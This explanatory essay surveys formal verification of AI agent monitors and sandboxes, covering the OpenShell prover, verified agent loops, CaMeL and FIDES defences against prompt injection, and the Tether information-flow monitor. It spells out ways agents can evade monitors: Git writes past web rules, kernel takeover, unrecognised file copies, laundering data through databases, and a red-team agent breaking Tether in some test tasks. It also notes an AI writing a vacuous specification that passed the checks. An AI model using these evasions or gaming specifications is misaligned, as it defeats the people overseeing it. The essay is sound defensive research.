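∀x ∈ effects. ∃a. a caused x, and the monitor checked a against Π and allowed it

The enforcement formula states complete mediation for an agent. If the formula is false, the agent can cause harm through a path that has no check, even though the policy proof is still valid.

NVIDIA's prover for OpenShell, the sandbox in Red Hat's test, tries to prove that a policy proposed for an agent stays within a boundary set by an operator. Watson explains that it uses Z3, one of the solvers that checked seL4's machine code, to search for an action that the policy allows and the boundary forbids. If there is none, every permission in the policy lies within the boundary. If there is one, the prover reports it, which gives reviewers something concrete to assess, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product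 page. Watson relates the prover to earlier proofs about access policies in Amazon's cloud.

*feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026) describes an April 2026 version of the prover that checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where the operator meant it only to read. For example, a policy might let an agent send read requests to GitHub's web interface but block write requests. Git uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, so rules about web requests do not apply to it, and an agent whose access token permits writing can still upload changes through Git. The prover can find this path because its model includes what each program and credential can do.

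According to NVIDIA (2026), a sandbox and a supervisor outside it enforce the policy, not the prover. The sandbox restricts files and processes, while the supervisor checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. An agent that took over the Linux kernel beneath them, as Red Hat warned might happen, could disable these checks even though the theorem about the policy would still be true.

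Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) also announces a Z3-based framework for proving facts about rules in its policy language, CEL. One reason for the framework is that AI agents now write such rules and can fit them too closely to existing tests. OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open policy language. One reason, according to Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026), is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning a procedure can always settle the comparison.

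### Proofs about the code that makes the decision

A correct policy can fail if the program that applies it has a bug. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified the loop that passes a model's actions to tools in PocketFlow, a small agent framework. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

In the proof, the model can return any value of the type Action, so the theorem covers every possible model, much as seL4's theorems cover every possible program. It guarantees that the loop:

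- reads files only inside the agent's workspace;
- calls only tools on an approved list;
- stops after a set number of steps.

Like the seL4 team, Moon and Varshney used forward simulation to connect a specification to a more detailed model of the code. Dafny then produced the Python program that runs.

The guarantee depends on a condition called effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect available to the agent goes through the verified loop. The theorem therefore assumes complete mediation. An agent that can run Python directly could avoid the loop. Even when effect exclusivity holds, if one approved tool is a general command line, the theorem allows anything that the command line can do.

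Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specifications and proofs, and in one experiment this went wrong. The specification template had no field for one agent's most important effects. When the AI model could see the agent's code, it left the closest field empty, so a safety condition about that field was true only because there was nothing to check. Dafny accepted the proof, which also passed three extra tests designed to catch poor specifications.

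*Agenra* (2026) proves properties of the functions that decide on live calls, using Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. These functions check a call and deduct any quota or approval before the tool runs, so an agent cannot use a single approval twice. The developers trust the Python code that carries calls to Lean. They also trust human reviewers, because the monitor can check whether an approval exists but not whether it was sensible.

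### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. The agent has to read the email, which may contain a prompt injection meant to make it send the report to somebody else.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design:

1. The planner sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report.
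2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the address, a quarantined model reads the email and returns the address as a value. This model cannot give instructions to the planner.

An injection in the email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. So CaMeL attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records against a policy before sending the report. Unlike seL4's capabilities, these capabilities don't give a program any authority.

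FIDES, which Costa and colleagues present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels the planner's conversation as well as the data. If the planner reads anything untrusted, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may then forbid many of the tools the planner needs. FIDES avoids this by putting a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it would raise the conversation's label. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the planner needs information from the contents, FIDES can restrict the form of the answer.

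A typical rule in such systems allows a call that sends data out only if:

recipients ⊆ readers

Everyone who would receive the data must have permission to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), like CaMeL and FIDES, assumes that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy. These systems are designed to stop outsiders from hijacking a well-behaved agent, not to contain a malicious one.

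Researchers have proved results about models of these designs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves information-flow properties in Lean for a small language that represents agents, and uses CaMeL's division of work as an example. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the original plan under the same monitor. In most of the cases it finds insecure, an attacker can make the real agent issue a permitted call that the reference agent could not.

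A result about a formal model may not apply to the program people run. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features of CaMeL's Python, such as exceptions and reflection, prevent strong guarantees about information flow. For example, whether a program stops with an error can reveal something about the data it handled. *PerMIT* (2026) proves theorems in Lean about the integrity of an agent's long-term memory, but argues by hand that the Lean model matches the system it describes. INTEGRITY-178B has a similar gap between its model and its C code.

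### Tracking a file through shell commands

CaMeL's policies apply to tools with known effects, such as sending an email. Coding agents often run arbitrary shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs a command to find out what it does.

Tether runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, while a proxy holds outgoing network requests. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, and converts them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean checks each action. Tether forwards a network request only if the monitor has allowed every action so far, and keeps the file changes only if the monitor allows the whole command.

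Suppose *servers.csv* has the label Sensitive and *report.txt* is Public. An agent runs three commands:

1. It uploads *report.txt* to GitHub. The monitor allows this.
2. It copies *servers.csv* over *report.txt*. The monitor allows this too, but *report.txt* is now Sensitive.
3. It uploads *report.txt* again. The monitor refuses.

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that judges each request separately cannot tell them apart. Sistla and colleagues point out that OpenShell and Cedar both work this way. Amazon's Dogwood can look back over past events, by default for up to 24 hours, but it needs a separate pattern for each chain of copies. With m ways of copying a file and chains of up to k copies, the number of patterns is:

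m + m² + … + mᵏ

With five ways of copying data, it would take 780 patterns to cover every chain of up to four copies. Tether needs one rule because the label moves with the data.

Its monitor keeps a label σ(r) for each file or network address r, and a label T for everything the agent has read. Let x ⊔ y be the stricter of two secrecy labels. Leaving out some details about folders, the main updates are:

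- Reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Copying r to d changes σ(d) to σ(r).
- Writing from the agent's own context to d changes σ(d) to σ(d) ⊔ T.

Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean, for every starting state and every finite sequence of allowed actions. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data never reads any. The central argument is a short induction. Only reading a file or receiving network data changes T, and the policy allows these actions only if the source is at most Sensitive. So if T is at most Sensitive before an action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards. The proof also has to show that data keep their labels as they move, since otherwise the agent could read a copy of a secret under a weaker label.

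Other properties are that Sensitive data never reach outside hosts and that an agent cannot gain administrator privileges after reading untrusted data. The prototype runs the same Lean definitions that the proofs are about, so the policy has no separate implementation that could contain errors.

Sistla and colleagues also proved a property they call non-bypassability, which means that no local rule can override a policy that its author has marked as required. They assume, rather than prove, that an agent cannot bypass the monitor. Tether cannot guarantee noninterference in general, because noninterference compares two possible runs and a monitor observes only one.

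### Turning events and text into labels

The Lean theorems are about abstract actions, so Tether is only as reliable as Isolate, the program that identifies those actions. Isolate keeps a list of the files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Isolate records a plain write if the process has read no files, a copy if it has read one, and a concatenation if it has read several. It passes these lists along when one process sends data to another.

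System calls do not show how a program used the data it read, so Isolate assumes that anything a process writes may contain any data it read earlier. If a script reads *a.txt* and then writes unrelated data to *b.txt*, Isolate treats *b.txt* as a copy of *a.txt*, which can block harmless work.

Missing a copy is worse. If the agent in the example made the copy in a way that Isolate did not recognise, *report.txt* would still be labelled Public and the second upload would succeed, even though every Lean theorem would still be true.

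Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating random flows of data between files, carrying them out with randomly chosen Linux mechanisms, and comparing the monitor's decisions and labels with the correct ones. They also told an AI agent to break through the monitor in ten test tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. These results are encouraging, but ten tasks cannot establish that Isolate recognises every way of moving data in Linux.

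Tether blocks some channels, including shared memory, because it cannot follow them. Databases are another problem because, under Tether's rules, an upload does not change the label of the service that receives it. If an agent could store a Sensitive file in a local database and read it back, the data would return with the database's own label, which might be lower than Sensitive. A policy can prevent this by blocking database connections, but many tasks need them.

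Somebody also has to assign the initial labels. If nobody marks *servers.csv* as Sensitive, Tether will let the agent publish it. Kästner (2026) notes that such methods often require extensive human annotation.

Free text is even harder to label. After an agent has read a confidential file, no simple rule can determine which sentences of its next email depend on that file. Tether labels everything in the agent's context as strictly as the most sensitive thing it has read. This is safe, but it also puts strict labels on text that doesn't depend on anything sensitive.

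Text can also make false claims, such as an injected note that says a customer has already approved a refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a monitor that ignores such claims and takes its facts from the company's own records, through a program called an adapter. A user's confirmation counts only once and only for the exact call the user saw. The monitor's decision depends on the records being right and on the adapter reading them correctly.

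### One command, from output to effect

The second upload of *report.txt* shows how much of the path from a model's output to its effect the proofs cover.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model outputs the upload command, and the agent can run it only through Tether | Assumed |
| Trial run | Linux runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and reports its system calls, while the proxy holds the request | Assumed |
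| Conversion | Isolate identifies the action as an upload of *report.txt* to GitHub | Tested |
| Label | *report.txt* is Sensitive because of the earlier copy | Proved, if the user labelled *servers.csv* correctly and Isolate recorded the copy |
| Decision | The monitor refuses the upload | Proved, if Lean's compiler and runtime work correctly |
| Effect | The proxy drops the request, and Tether discards any file changes | Assumed, with some testing of the whole system |

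The proofs cover the middle of a tool call's path, but the steps that make mediation complete come before and after it and depend on Linux, the tracing software, the disposable file system and the proxy. Sistla and colleagues include all of these in the trusted computing base and do not consider attacks on the kernel. Moon and Varshney leave the sandbox, kernel and hardware outside their proof, and cite Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that Red Hat used, as an example of the danger.

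### What would a verified kernel add?

A builder could put the agent and its copy of Linux in one seL4 partition and the proxy in another, and give only the proxy access to the network driver. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier Mail Service example, the agent could then reach the network only through the proxy, even if it took over its copy of Linux.

*Kairos* (2026) similarly proposes placing its monitor at the boundary where data enter and leave an isolated environment. It argues that a monitor there covers every channel, provided the isolation holds, whereas a monitor at the tool call covers only the actions an agent declares. A verified kernel would provide strong evidence that the isolation holds.

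However, a monitor at the boundary has less information. Tether relies on Linux to report which process read which file. If Linux runs inside the agent's partition, an agent that takes it over can falsify those reports. The proxy can rely only on what crosses the boundary, such as network packets and requests for files. It would have to treat everything the partition sends as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive data the partition has received. Once the agent had read *servers.csv*, it could no longer upload even a public report.

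Wang and Zheng recommend dividing the task into stages, which would reduce this problem. But verifying the kernel does not show that Isolate identifies actions correctly or that users choose suitable labels.

### How much useful work do the checks block?

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

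| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
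| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether could follow, which makes it less impressive. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena can be judged only by understanding the content, as when an agent puts malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can detect but must either block or ask the user about. Auto Mode can try to judge content, but it missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

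The rate of false alarms could also be higher in practice. The team refined its policy using runs from the benchmarks, so the policy may suit those tasks better than new ones. However, some of the blocks counted as false alarms were justified. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and 7 involved contact with undeclared hosts. The other 17 involved reading secret files, often because the agent had opened them while searching a whole disk.

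The figures count blocked runs. The runs were recordings, so the agent could not try another approach after a refusal, and the share of tasks it would have failed to complete is unknown.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack and Tether blocks 4.7% of the harmless runs, it will stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in some of these cases instead of refusing, but a user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may well approve a harmful one too.
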